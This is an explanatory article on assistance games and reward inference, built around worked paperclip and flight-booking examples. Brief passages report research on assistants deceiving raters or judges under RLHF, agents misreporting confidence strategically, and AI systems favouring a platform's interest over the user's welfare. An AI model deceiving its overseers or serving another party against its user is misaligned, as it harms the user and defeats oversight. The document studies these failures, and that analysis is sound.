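# Assistance games and the cost of acting on the wrong idea of what a person wants

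## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant pursue the same objective, but only the person knows all of it. The assistant has to act on her behalf anyway, and learn what she wants from what she does and says. Researchers use the model to work out what a good assistant would do, and what the person loses when the assistant is wrong about what she wants. Many researchers call the assistant a "robot", though it is often software.

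*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent picks an itinerary with an extremely long layover. She would rather have avoided the layover but didn't rule it out, and the ticket may be nonrefundable. The agent can make this mistake without having any wishes of its own, because it optimised the price, which was the part of her objective that she wrote down, and had no information about the rest.

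In decision theory, a *reward* is a number that scores what happens at one step. For the traveler, it might be minus the fare, minus some amount for every hour in an airport. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what to do in each situation. In a Markov decision process, the standard model for planning, a decision-maker sees the state of the world, picks an action and collects a reward. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision-maker can't see part of the state. It therefore needs a *belief*, a probability distribution over what the unseen part could be, which it revises as evidence comes in. For the booking agent, the unseen part is how much the traveler minds waiting.

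### The rules

The usual definition comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which also gave the game its other name, CIRL. In the paper's worked example, a human and an assistant make office supplies.

| Part of the game | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The situation, which both players see | Paperclips and staples in stock, and the round number |
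| Human's actions, A_H | What the human can do | Make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| Assistant's actions, A_R | What the assistant can do | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| Transitions, T | Probabilities of the next state, given the state and both actions | New items join the stock |
| Hidden preference, θ | The part of the objective that only the human sees | A number from 0 to 1: the weight on paperclips |
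| Shared reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | One score that goes to both players | θ × paperclips made + (1 − θ) × staples made |
| Prior, P₀ | The starting distribution over states and θ, which both players know | Every θ equally likely |
| Discount, γ | How much later rewards count | 1, so both rounds count in full |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, and then the game moves to the next state. In the office example, only the human's action counts in the first round and only the assistant's in the second.

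If θ = 0.2, a staple is worth 0.8 to the human and a paperclip is worth 0.2. She makes two staples, for a reward of 1.6. The assistant sees this, shifts its belief toward staples and makes 90 of them, for a reward of 72. If it had ignored her and made 50 of each, the reward would have been 50, whatever the value of θ. Making 90 paperclips would have given a reward of 18.

Both players receive the reward, but the assistant never observes it, because its policy takes in only states and actions. If it could, it could often calculate θ from a single reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that, because the players share a prior, either can compute the assistant's belief once the human's policy is given. The human can therefore know what the assistant currently thinks she wants, and can pick an action that corrects that belief. The same paper stresses that the meaning of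 an action depends on the whole policy behind it. If someone who always makes whatever she likes better makes two staples, the assistant learns only that θ is below one half. It learns more if she would have made one of each when nearly indifferent, because two staples then also rule out near-indifference.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards over the possible values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding such a pair reduces to solving a single POMDP.

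### From a hidden goal to a second player

The idea is a little older than the name "assistance game". *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that watches someone work toward a goal, such as cooking a particular dish or finding a folder on a computer. The assistant can observe everything about the world except that goal. The assistant and the person take turns acting, and all rewards are measured from the person's point of view. Fern and colleagues called this a hidden-goal Markov decision process.

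Their definition takes the person's policy as given, along with the states and the transition probabilities. That policy "need not be optimal in any sense". It gives the probability of each action for the current state and goal, and the assistant's job is to do as well as possible given that policy. This makes the person part of the environment. She reacts to what the assistant does to the world, but in this model she can't consider what the assistant is learning from her or change her behavior for its benefit.

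In CIRL, the human is a player who also chooses a policy. She has a reason to teach the assistant because its later actions earn reward for her, and the assistant has a reason to learn because its reward is the same as hers. Neither player's objective has to include teaching or learning explicitly. In the office example, her own two items are worth at most 2, but what the assistant learns from them determines what it does with up to 90.

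Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed CIRL to improve on an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a person's behavior. They saw two flaws in using the older method to align an assistant. One is that it assumes the person is doing the task efficiently. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are than to make a cup efficiently.

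The other flaw is that a robot that infers a human's reward function and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself when the human wants coffee. In an interview by Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches somebody's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. She wants the robot to have coffee ready by the time she has washed her face. An assistance game avoids this flaw because the reward depends on the state of the world, so her having coffee earns the same reward whoever made it. The assistant's best action is then often one that complements hers instead of repeating it.

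In an assistance game, the person and the assistant have identical payoffs by definition, so every failure comes from what the assistant doesn't know. Economists, by contrast, study employers and employees whose interests differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that identical payoffs suit AI, since a designer who could state the correct reward function could program it in. But reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward, can leave a system optimising something other than the reward it trained on, and an assistance game doesn't model that failure. Lawrence Chan, who worked on a follow-up as an intern at Berkeley in 2017, recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that few people then understood how reinforcement learning could fail this way.

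### Learning a reward first, or learning while helping

The main alternative to an assistance game is to learn a reward function and then optimise it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A reward model learns to predict the user's feedback, and a separate agent trains by reinforcement learning to score well under that model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the dominant way to train chat assistants, follows this plan, with people comparing or rating a model's answers.

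Training the reward model separately from the agent has practical advantages. The user doesn't have to judge every action the agent takes during training, which can run to weeks of simulated play. Engineers can test the reward model on its own to tell a bad objective from bad behavior. They can also switch to a more capable agent later without starting over.

In an assistance game, a single policy both learns what the person wants and acts on it, and it values information by how that information could improve its later actions. Suppose the booking agent could pay a small fee to hold the cheap fare while it asks about layovers. The hold is worth the fee only if the answer might change the booking. An agent that treats its current reward estimate as final has no reason to pay for the hold, however accurate the estimate is. Leike and colleagues also keep updating the reward model while the agent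 trains, but in an assistance game the agent takes account of what it could still learn when it chooses its actions.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make two criticisms of RLHF in *AssistanceZero*. First, people who rate answers can be fooled, so training on their ratings rewards answers that merely look helpful. Second, RLHF typically scores a single reply, so it does little to encourage a clarifying question whose benefit comes two messages later. In an assistance game, the score depends on θ itself, so fooling the human doesn't raise it.

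That last claim is true by definition inside the model, but it is harder to guarantee in practice, because someone has to supply the score. For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues propose drawing tasks from a large set of written descriptions, having one language model play the human, and having another judge the outcome against the description. An assistant trained this way gains nothing by deceiving the simulated human, but it could still gain by deceiving the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues promise only "less incentive for deception".

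Their experiment, in a building game based on Minecraft, favored the assistance game. Participants rated its assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They didn't test RLHF because the standard method doesn't allow for a second player, and because raters would struggle to say whether, for instance, a step left was more useful than a step up. The case against RLHF therefore rests only on the argument about incentives.

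Chan judges the field more harshly. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022 the default was to train a reward model on human preferences and optimise a neural network against it, with no human acting alongside the network and no explicit account of what the human might be unsure of. The Minecraft result weakens his first criticism more than his second, because that game had more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

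### Can a person play her half?

Leike and colleagues raised two objections. First, the assistant does well only if the prior gives reasonable weight to what the person really wants, so a designer who couldn't specify a reward function now has to specify a distribution over reward functions. Second, an optimal pair of policies includes one for the person, and nobody can prescribe how she will behave. An efficient pair might even have her send θ to the assistant in some code and then leave the task to it. But if she could read off her own θ, she could have given it to an ordinary reinforcement learner without playing the game. People usually aren't aware of all their preferences, and Leike and colleagues suspect that they reveal them more easily by choosing. Ellis and Huang later found modest support for this in choices between lotteries. An AI agent that had seen a subject's earlier choices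 predicted the later ones slightly better than an agent that had the subject's written instructions.

Hadfield-Menell concedes much of this. The 2016 paper called it "clearly infeasible" to program both players with an agreed strategy. When Filan suggested that the human could simply type out her reward function, Hadfield-Menell agreed that this solves the game but called the solution "incredibly brittle". If the assistant decodes the message differently from how she encoded it, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad, and even a small mismatch could leave it minimising what she wants. Demonstrations carry less information but fail less badly, since they rely only on people roughly doing what they want. He regards assistance games primarily as an analytical tool, and doubts that building a current system as the solution to one would, on its own, do much to reduce existential risk.

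One response is to keep the game but stop prescribing the human's policy. Laidlaw and colleagues fitted a model of the human to recordings of real players, then trained an assistant to perform as well as possible alongside that model. Shah and colleagues had shown in 2020 that this problem is a POMDP. In a sense, this approach makes the human part of the environment again, as she was in Fern and colleagues' work. The model can still include teaching if real people teach, but its accuracy now has to be checked against data.

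Communication can also be part of the game's actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach for assistants built on language models. The actions include the user's requests, answers and corrections and the assistant's questions, and θ is a description of the user's intent in everyday language. The reward falls when the user has to read a question, write an answer or receive the wrong help. Sending all of θ at the start now lowers the reward, so the best policy may be for the assistant to ask one question and then start work.

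The two players could also work out a convention by practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives one learning procedure for the human and one for the assistant, and their joint play improves over T rounds. Their total shortfall, measured against 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies would earn, grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total grows only as the square root of T. The human no longer needs to be given a finished policy, but she must still learn by a particular procedure, and the faster rate requires some of the prior agreement that Leike and colleagues thought unrealistic.

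"The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit", a follow-up by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and others, drops the assumption that people know their own θ. The human finds out what she likes by trying things, as someone might with durian, so the assistant shouldn't treat her first choice as a settled taste. This makes inference harder, because the assistant now needs a belief about what she believes she likes.

The objection about the prior has no comparable answer. Hadfield-Menell would fit the prior to data when a product has many users, and keep it as broad as possible when checking for worst cases. But he thinks it matters more which possibilities the prior includes at all. As Filan put it to him, evidence can correct a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not one that leaves out the truth. Hadfield-Menell's example was Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they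 regret it.

A person can therefore lose out in three ways. Suppose the human in the office example prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.8. First, the assistant may have a wrong belief. If it has seen too little of her behavior, it may think she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 18 to her, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 72. Second, it may have a wrong human model. If she made two staples because the paperclip machine had jammed, the assistant may mistake that for a preference. Third, the objective may leave out something she cares about, such as the noise the machines make at night, which no value of θ represents.

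## Combining a known task reward with a hidden preference

A builder usually does know part of the objective. A booking agent can read fares, and it doesn't have to watch the traveler to find out that she would rather pay less. A common way to use this knowledge is to write the reward as a sum of a known part and a hidden part:

R = R_task + λ · R_pref(θ)

R_task is the task reward, R_pref is a preference term that depends on the hidden preference θ, and λ is the weight of that term relative to the task. For the traveler, R_task could be minus the fare, and R_pref could be minus θ times the hours of layover, where θ is what she would pay to avoid one hour. Suppose one ticket costs $900 with a 14-hour layover and another costs $1,050 with a 3-hour layover. With λ = 1, the agent buys the more expensive ticket if it thinks θ is above about $13.60, because she would then pay more than $150 to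 avoid the extra 11 hours. With λ = 0.5, it buys that ticket only if it thinks θ is above about $27.

Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, use this sum for simulated robots that feed, bathe or scratch a simulated person. The task reward is for doing the job, such as bringing a spoon to the mouth without spilling. The preference reward depends on how hard the robot presses, how fast it moves and how often it breaks and renews contact. Simulated people differ in how much they care about each of these three things, but the three always share a fixed budget. Hinckeldey and colleagues describe this budget as 40 to 50% of the maximum reward, but by their upper bounds it is half of the total for scratching and bathing and about 29% for the other three tasks. The designers chose the budget, which plays the role of λ.

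### The office example as a sum

In the office example, the reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, which seems to have no known part. But the same reward can be written as

½(p + q) + (θ − ½)(p − q)

The first term, which the assistant knows, gives half a point for every item. The second term depends on θ, and its true weight is λ = 1.

The assistant acts last, so it can't learn anything more about θ before it chooses. Its expected reward is the average of θp + (1 − θ)q over its belief. Because this reward is linear in θ, the average is mp + (1 − m)q, where m is the mean of θ under the belief. The expected reward is 90(1 − m) for 90 staples, 90m for 90 paperclips, and 50 for 50 of each. The assistant should make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each if m is in between.

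Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in any game where the human first demonstrates and the assistant then acts alone, the assistant should act as if the mean θ were the true one. The same reasoning applies over many steps because, when the assistant can learn nothing more about θ, a policy leads to the same events with the same probabilities whatever θ is, so its expected total reward is still linear in θ.

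The result depends on the reward being linear in θ. If a paperclip were worth θ² and every θ from 0 to 1 were equally likely, a paperclip would be worth 1/3 on average, but plugging in the mean θ of 1/2 would give 1/4. The assistant would then have to average the reward over the possible values of θ.

Planning with only the mean of θ also requires that the assistant can learn nothing more. An assistant that is sure θ is ½ and one that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both have a mean of ½, so both make 50 of each. Only the second has anything left to learn, and it would gain a great deal from one question if it could still ask.

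Because the assistant acts on the mean, the human can predict how it will respond to her two items. Suppose θ is a little under ½. If she makes two staples and the assistant follows with 90, the total is worth 92(1 − θ) to her. If she makes one of each and the assistant follows with 50 of each, the total is worth 51. One of each is better for her when θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, below 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed this equilibrium. If she considered only her own two items, she would make one of each only when θ is exactly ½. At θ = 0.49, making one of each gives her 0.02 less in the first round and 4.1 more in the second.

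### Setting the weight

Now suppose the builder gets λ wrong. The assistant maximizes ½(p + q) + λ(m − ½)(p − q), so 90 of one kind scores 45 plus 90λ times the distance between m and ½. That exceeds 50 only when the distance is more than 1/(18λ).

| λ | The assistant makes 50 of each when its mean θ is |
|---|---|
| 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | between 0.39 and 0.61 |
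| 1 (the true weight) | between 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 10 | between 0.494 and 0.506 |

For any λ from 0 to 1/9, the assistant makes 50 of each, regardless of how many staples it has seen her make. A small positive weight can therefore have no effect, because the assistant has only three actions and the preference term never gets big enough to change which one scores highest. With λ = 10, the assistant makes ten fewer items to satisfy a preference she barely has.

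If the belief is accurate, the human loses at most 5 in this game when λ is too large, but she can lose 40 when it is too small. A small λ protects her when the belief is wrong, though, because the assistant then always makes 50 of each and never 90 of the thing she doesn't want. The best weight depends on how much the builder trusts the inferred preference.

In an experiment with a simulated off-road robot, giving more weight to a learned preference reward helped when the reward model was better and hurt when it was worse. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added λ times a reward learned from 350 human comparisons to the robot's task reward, after putting both on a common scale. When they trained the reward model on the comparisons alone, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the rate at which blinded evaluators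 preferred the robot's paths from 33% to 23%. When they also penalized large or jumpy reward values during training, the same increase in λ raised the rate from 68% to 82%. There were only three evaluators and four test scenes, so the sizes of these effects are rough.

### Choosing the possible preferences and the prior

The assistant can't learn a preference outside Θ, the set of possible θ, whatever evidence it sees. In the office example, Θ leaves out the preferences of anyone who dislikes paperclips, wants equal numbers of paperclips and staples for a starter kit, or values the ninetieth staple less than the first.

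The builder also has to decide whether θ stays the same throughout the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep it fixed, so evidence about it accumulates. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* limits θ to a finite list of preferences and lets it change every round, as it might for someone who needs staples on Monday and paperclips on Tuesday. Earlier rounds can still teach the assistant how she tends to signal her preferences, but what she wanted in one round doesn't necessarily show what she wants in the next.

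The prior determines what the assistant does before it observes anything. A uniform prior has a mean of ½, so the assistant starts by making 50 of each. A builder who thinks most customers favor paperclips might choose a prior with a mean of 0.6, and the assistant would start by making 90 paperclips.

When an assistant learns by practicing with simulated people, those people act as its prior over what a person might want. In their hardest test, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained a robot with the five simulated partners who cared most about speed, then tested it with 625 others. The robot performed substantially worse with the new partners, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to their preferences. The drop was much smaller when the researchers used more training partners or chose them at random.

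### Why behavior often doesn't fix the scale

Suppose the traveler always takes the shorter layover when two flights cost the same. She has shown that θ is positive, but not whether an hour is worth $5 or $50 to her. To learn how heavily to weigh her preference against the fare, the agent needs to see her choose between flights where the shorter layover costs more.

Under the usual model of a fallible person, her mistakes don't reveal the scale either, even though people choose more carefully when more is at stake. In this model, called Boltzmann rationality, she picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Because the formula contains only the product of β and value, someone who cares twice as much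 but has half the β behaves identically.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem in competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake looks the same as a careless player with a lot at stake. To tell them apart, they assume a fixed overall size for the reward weights. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimate still gets the relative importance of the features right, but all the weights are too large or too small by the same factor. Such an estimate is good enough for predicting the player but not for adding to a task reward that has its own units.

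In the office example the two weights, θ and 1 − θ, add up to one, which fixes their size. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that this kind of constraint makes it possible to distinguish the weights from the person's consistency, provided that her options differ in enough independent ways. The office example doesn't meet that condition, because each of the person's actions makes two items, so she can only swap staples for paperclips one for one.

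Suppose she considers only her own two items and picks two staples over two paperclips about 77% of the time. That fits θ = 0.2 with β = 1, θ = 0.4 with β = 3, and θ = 0.46 with β = 7.5. The assistant should make 90 staples if θ is 0.2 or 0.4, but 50 of each if it is 0.46. Watching her for longer would only make the 77% estimate more precise. Giving her the option of making a single staple would help, because the assistant could learn from how often she took it how much one more staple is worth relative to her rate of mistakes.

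The choice of units for each hypothesis's rewards is arbitrary, but it affects the average and can change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she values only paperclips and a 30% chance that she values only staples. If an item she values is worth 1 under either hypothesis, making 90 paperclips has the highest expected reward, at 63. Now suppose the builder had written the staple hypothesis with a value of 4 per staple and a β one quarter as large. The hypothesis would predict the same behavior, so the probabilities would not change. But 90 staples would have an expected reward of 108, so the assistant would make staples instead.

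Another ambiguity, called potential shaping, is harmless. A reward function can add a bonus whenever a certain state is entered and subtract the same amount when it is left. With a correction for discounting, this never changes which policy is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping a reward and multiplying it by a positive constant amounts to rescaling the total return and adding a constant. In the sum R_task + λ · R_pref, adding a constant to the return from the preference term doesn't affect which policy is best, but rescaling that term has the same effect as changing λ.

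### Preferences inferred from the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer the hidden preference from evidence available before the assistant acts. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. It is unlikely to have survived by luck, so she probably cares about it.

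Their algorithm considers the paths that Alice could have taken to bring about the present state of the room. It weighs each path by how likely a Boltzmann-rational person with a given θ would be to take it, and then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely. The robot optimises

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

where θ_Alice holds the inferred reward weights and θ_spec holds the weights in the instruction. In this version λ multiplies the known part, so a large λ means that the inferred preferences count for less.

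In small grid worlds, the robot went around the vase. Without any instruction, it continued harvesting apples after seeing some in a basket. In another test, Alice's toy train was running and one of her two batteries was gone, and the robot put the remaining battery into the train before it stopped. Two other methods, which penalize changes to the world, treated using the battery as damage. Even in the easier version, where the robot was explicitly rewarded for keeping the train running, they succeeded only if the penalty had a small weight.

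The battery test also shows that this evidence can be ambiguous. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because a missing battery fits either preference almost equally well. In the office, a full box of staples beside an empty box of paperclips might mean that she prefers staples, or that she uses paperclips as fast as she can get them.

The strength of an inferred preference depends on how long the algorithm assumes Alice has been working. Collecting two apples in a few steps suggests that she is keen on apples, while taking 100 steps to do it suggests that she hardly cares. So the scale problem comes up again, and λ has to correct for it. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they compared, which they could do because they had written the true reward for the test environments themselves. A builder who needs to infer the reward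 wouldn't have the true one to tune against.

The inferred reward and the instruction also tend to conflict. The inferred reward mostly favors leaving things as they are, because it comes from assuming that Alice made them that way on purpose, while the instruction usually requires a change. Shah and colleagues also tried treating the instruction as a prior, so that the inferred weights started out close to it. A prior looks more principled than a weighted sum, but it assumes that the instruction resembles what Alice was already doing, when she probably gave it because she wanted something different. The two methods performed about equally well, with slight evidence that the sum was more robust. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants.

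The method can't infer preferences that Alice never had to act on. When the vase stood far from any path she would have taken, the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it. The robot did better when it wasn't told where Alice had started, because her path from some of the possible starting points would have passed the vase. The experiments also relied on a complete model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features, which included broken vases.

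### When the partner has a different reward

In an assistance game, both players collect the same reward. A *hidden-utility Markov game* drops this assumption. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a two-player Markov game with a task reward R_t and a hidden reward R_w that only the partner can see. The partner maximizes R_w and the assistant maximizes R_t. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can get more of their own reward by changing only their own policy.

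| Form | The person maximizes | The assistant maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| One reward with a hidden parameter (assistance game) | R(θ) | R(θ), averaged over its belief |
| Instruction plus inferred preferences | θ_Alice, before the robot arrives | θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec |
| Hidden-utility Markov game | R_w | R_t |

For the assistant, this is the case λ = 0. If the task reward in the office were the total number of items, the assistant would make 50 of each for everyone. It has a reason to learn the partner's preferences only while she is still acting, because knowing them helps it predict what she will do next.

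Yu and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup. In one kitchen the onions are close and the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns points faster. Earlier methods trained the assistant only with partners who maximized the score, so those partners all cooked onions. When a human started a tomato soup, the assistant added an onion, which made the soup worthless.

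Yu and colleagues instead gave the training partners random hidden rewards for events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Their assistant averaged 278 points with a scripted partner that only added tomatoes, compared with 16 to 23 for the earlier methods. In a study with 60 volunteers, people who could play however they liked clearly preferred their assistant.

Yu and colleagues treated these human ratings as the fundamental measure, although they had trained the assistant only to score points. Ratings and points agreed because spoiling someone's soup also loses points. The same training would have taught the assistant to take over the pots and cook onions alone if that had scored more. Researchers still use this form. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to read a record of a partner's recent games and predict the response that would score best with that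 partner.

### Some hidden reward fits any behavior

To justify using hidden rewards to generate partners, Yu and colleagues proved that for any human policy that depends only on the current state, there is a hidden reward under which the game has an equilibrium where the human follows exactly that policy. This lemma therefore doesn't cover someone who adjusts to what the assistant did earlier.

The proof starts from her policy and gives the assistant the policy that earns the most task reward alongside it. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, it is part of her environment, and she faces a one-player problem. Yu and colleagues assume that she also gets a bonus, with weight α, for varying her choices, which makes her Boltzmann-rational with β = 1/α. The difference in value between two actions is then α times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The reward for her most frequent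 action in each state can be any number, and the proof works out the other rewards from it.

Suppose someone in the office makes two staples 90% of the time and takes each of the other two options 5% of the time. With α = 1, a reward of 0 for two staples and −2.9 for each of the others reproduces this behavior. Rewards of 100 and 97.1 also reproduce it, and with α = 10, rewards of 0 and −29 do too. Without the bonus for variety, the lemma would be trivial, because every policy is optimal under a reward that is always zero.

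*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) has a parallel result for a single decision-maker. If the observed policy gives every action a nonzero probability, then for any values assigned to the states, there is a reward function that is consistent with those values and produces that policy.

The lemma is useful for generating training partners, since hidden rewards can in principle produce any fixed way of playing. But it also means that finding a reward that fits someone's behavior is no evidence that she wants what it rewards. The person who makes staples 90% of the time might like staples, or might be standing next to the staple machine. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves something similar for comparisons between pairs of options. Whatever values one assigns to the options, some set of default tendencies will reproduce the person's choices exactly, and a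 prior, a larger model or more of the same data can't show which values are right on their own.

With a narrower set of rewards, a builder can at least discover that none of them fits the person's behavior. Under θp + (1 − θ)q, a Boltzmann-rational person who leans toward staples must make one of each more often than two paperclips. The person in the example does both equally often, so no θ fits, and a builder who checked would learn that something in the model was wrong. Yu and colleagues also narrowed the set in practice, to weighted sums of game events. Even then, many different weights produced nearly the same partner. With these near-duplicates removed, the assistant scored much better in two of the three kitchens where they tested this.

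A reward found this way may also be unreliable if it is reused after the assistant changes its policy. The proof builds R_w for one particular assistant, whose behavior is part of the human's environment. A new policy changes that environment, so two rewards that predicted the same human behavior under the old policy can predict different behavior under the new one.

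## Measuring what the human loses when the assistant chooses differently

The simplest way to judge an assistant is to count how often it picks what the human would have picked. This is its match rate. The welfare loss, which decision theorists call regret, also takes account of how much each mistake costs her:

loss = value of the best available choice − value of the assistant's choice

Both values are calculated using her true objective. Suppose the office assistant's belief about θ has a mean of 0.6, so it makes 90 paperclips.

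| True θ | Best choice | Value of the best choice | Value of 90 paperclips | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90 paperclips | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 90 staples | 72 | 18 | 54 |

Each of the last two rows counts as one mismatch in the match rate, but she loses almost eleven times as much from the mistake when θ is 0.2.

An assistant that aims for a high match rate can also make her worse off. Suppose it has to act before it has seen anything, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Making 50 of each is always worth 50 to her, but it is the best choice only when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, so it matches one time in nine. Making 90 paperclips would match four times in nine, but would be worth only 45 on average.

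If the assistant knew θ, it would make 90 of whichever item she preferred in eight cases out of nine, which would be worth 70 to her on average. In the ninth, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The overall average would be about 67.8, so she loses 17.8 on average when the assistant doesn't know θ. No information about θ can be worth more than that for this decision.

A person can lose something even when the assistant makes the best decision it can. With a uniform prior, that decision is to make 50 of each, and someone who values only staples still loses 40. Researchers therefore choose the comparison to suit the question. For example, the "assistance regret" in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* compares what the two players earn with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

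A loss of 54 is also hard to interpret without knowing how much was at stake. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which is about AI agents that report their confidence strategically, expresses a user's loss as a share of what an honest agent would have added:

100 × (W_honest − W_user) / (W_honest − W_none)

Here the W terms are the user's welfare with an honest agent, the actual agent, and no agent. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves this percentage unchanged. Above 100%, the user would have done better without the agent. If every agent is strategic, the percentage for a naive user exceeds 100% when fewer than 64% of agents are capable of the work. A sophisticated user can recover the loss from being exploited, but nobody can recover the information that the agents' misreporting destroys.

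Compared on the same scale with a fully informed assistant instead of the honest one, the human in the office loses about 26% because her assistant doesn't fully know what she wants. She can't lose more than 100%, because no item has negative value to her, but the traveler can if her agent buys a nonrefundable ticket she would never have bought.

### Misunderstanding the person or serving someone else

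If θ is 0.2, an assistant might make 90 paperclips because it thinks θ is 0.6, or because it knows θ is 0.2 but earns an extra point per paperclip from a supplier. In the second case, the paperclips score 108 for the assistant, compared with 100 for 50 of each and 72 for 90 staples. The human loses 54 in both cases, but more evidence about her preferences would help only in the first.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, separate these two causes in a model of an AI agent that decides how much someone works. The agent ranks the options by

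A = Û + b

where Û is its representation of her welfare and b is any additional objective, such as a labor platform's interest in completed work. Delegation is faithful when Û is correct and b is zero. An agent with b = 0 can still harm her if Û is wrong, for instance because it underestimates how tiring the work is. An assistance game rules out b by definition.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the total loss from what they call the marginal execution wedge, which is the effect on her true welfare of earning one more dollar, starting from what the agent chose:

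ξ = u′(c) × (1 − t) − v′(h) / w

Here u′(c) is the value to her of spending another dollar, t is the tax rate on that dollar, v′(h) is the burden on her of another hour's work, and w is her hourly wage. The agent has her working too much if ξ is negative and too little if it is positive.

Suppose she earns $30 an hour, pays no tax, and finds working h hours a week as bad as losing 0.375h² dollars. She would choose 40 hours. If the agent chooses 42, she loses $1.50 a week and the wedge is −0.05. If it chooses 50, she loses $37.50 and the wedge is −0.25, so each further dollar she earns leaves her 25 cents worse off. The error is five times as large but the loss is 25 times as large, because welfare is nearly flat around her best choice. Someone who found extra hours much more tiring would lose more from the same two-hour error.

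A government sees what people earn but not the rule their agents follow. Zhang and colleagues construct pairs of economies with the same incomes and the same responses to taxation, in which the same tax reform affects welfare differently. If agents are overworking people, a tax that reduces hours does some good that can't be seen in the income data.

The experiment gave five AI systems a list of 27 possible working weeks, from 5 to 70 hours. Each week had a score for the user's wellbeing, which combined take-home pay, fatigue and any shortfall below a basic weekly need. When told to serve only the user, the systems picked the week with the highest score in all 450 runs. In another 3,600 runs, the prompt described a platform that wanted more completed work and let the system decide how to balance this against the user's wellbeing. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

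| System | Best option chosen, out of 720 runs | Average change in hours | Average loss | Average loss per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 711 | +0.03 | 0.07 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 684 | −0.07 | 1.66 | 33 |
| GLM | 635 | −0.70 | 16.02 | 136 |
| GPT-mini | 513 | +1.54 | 16.16 | 56 |
| Qwen | 496 | +0.15 | 15.43 | 50 |

GLM chose the best option much more often than Qwen, but the user lost slightly more on average with GLM. When GLM missed the best option, it usually cut the hours of the highest earner, for whom a wrong choice could lose a lot. Its worst choice lost 1,024 points, each worth about a dollar of weekly take-home pay. The average change in hours is also a poor guide to the user's loss. Qwen's average is close to zero because it raised hours in 132 runs and lowered them in 92.

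These losses don't show that the systems disobeyed, since the prompt allowed them to give the platform some weight. The perfect record in the faithful runs is also limited evidence of ability, because the systems only had to find the largest number in a list. In a follow-up, they made the right top choice in all 89 valid responses when the scores were shown, but in only 26 of 90 when they had to calculate the scores from a formula. Claude accounted for 18 of those 26. An agent can therefore have the right objective, serve nobody else, and still leave the user worse off by miscalculating.

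### When a misaligned agent is worth using

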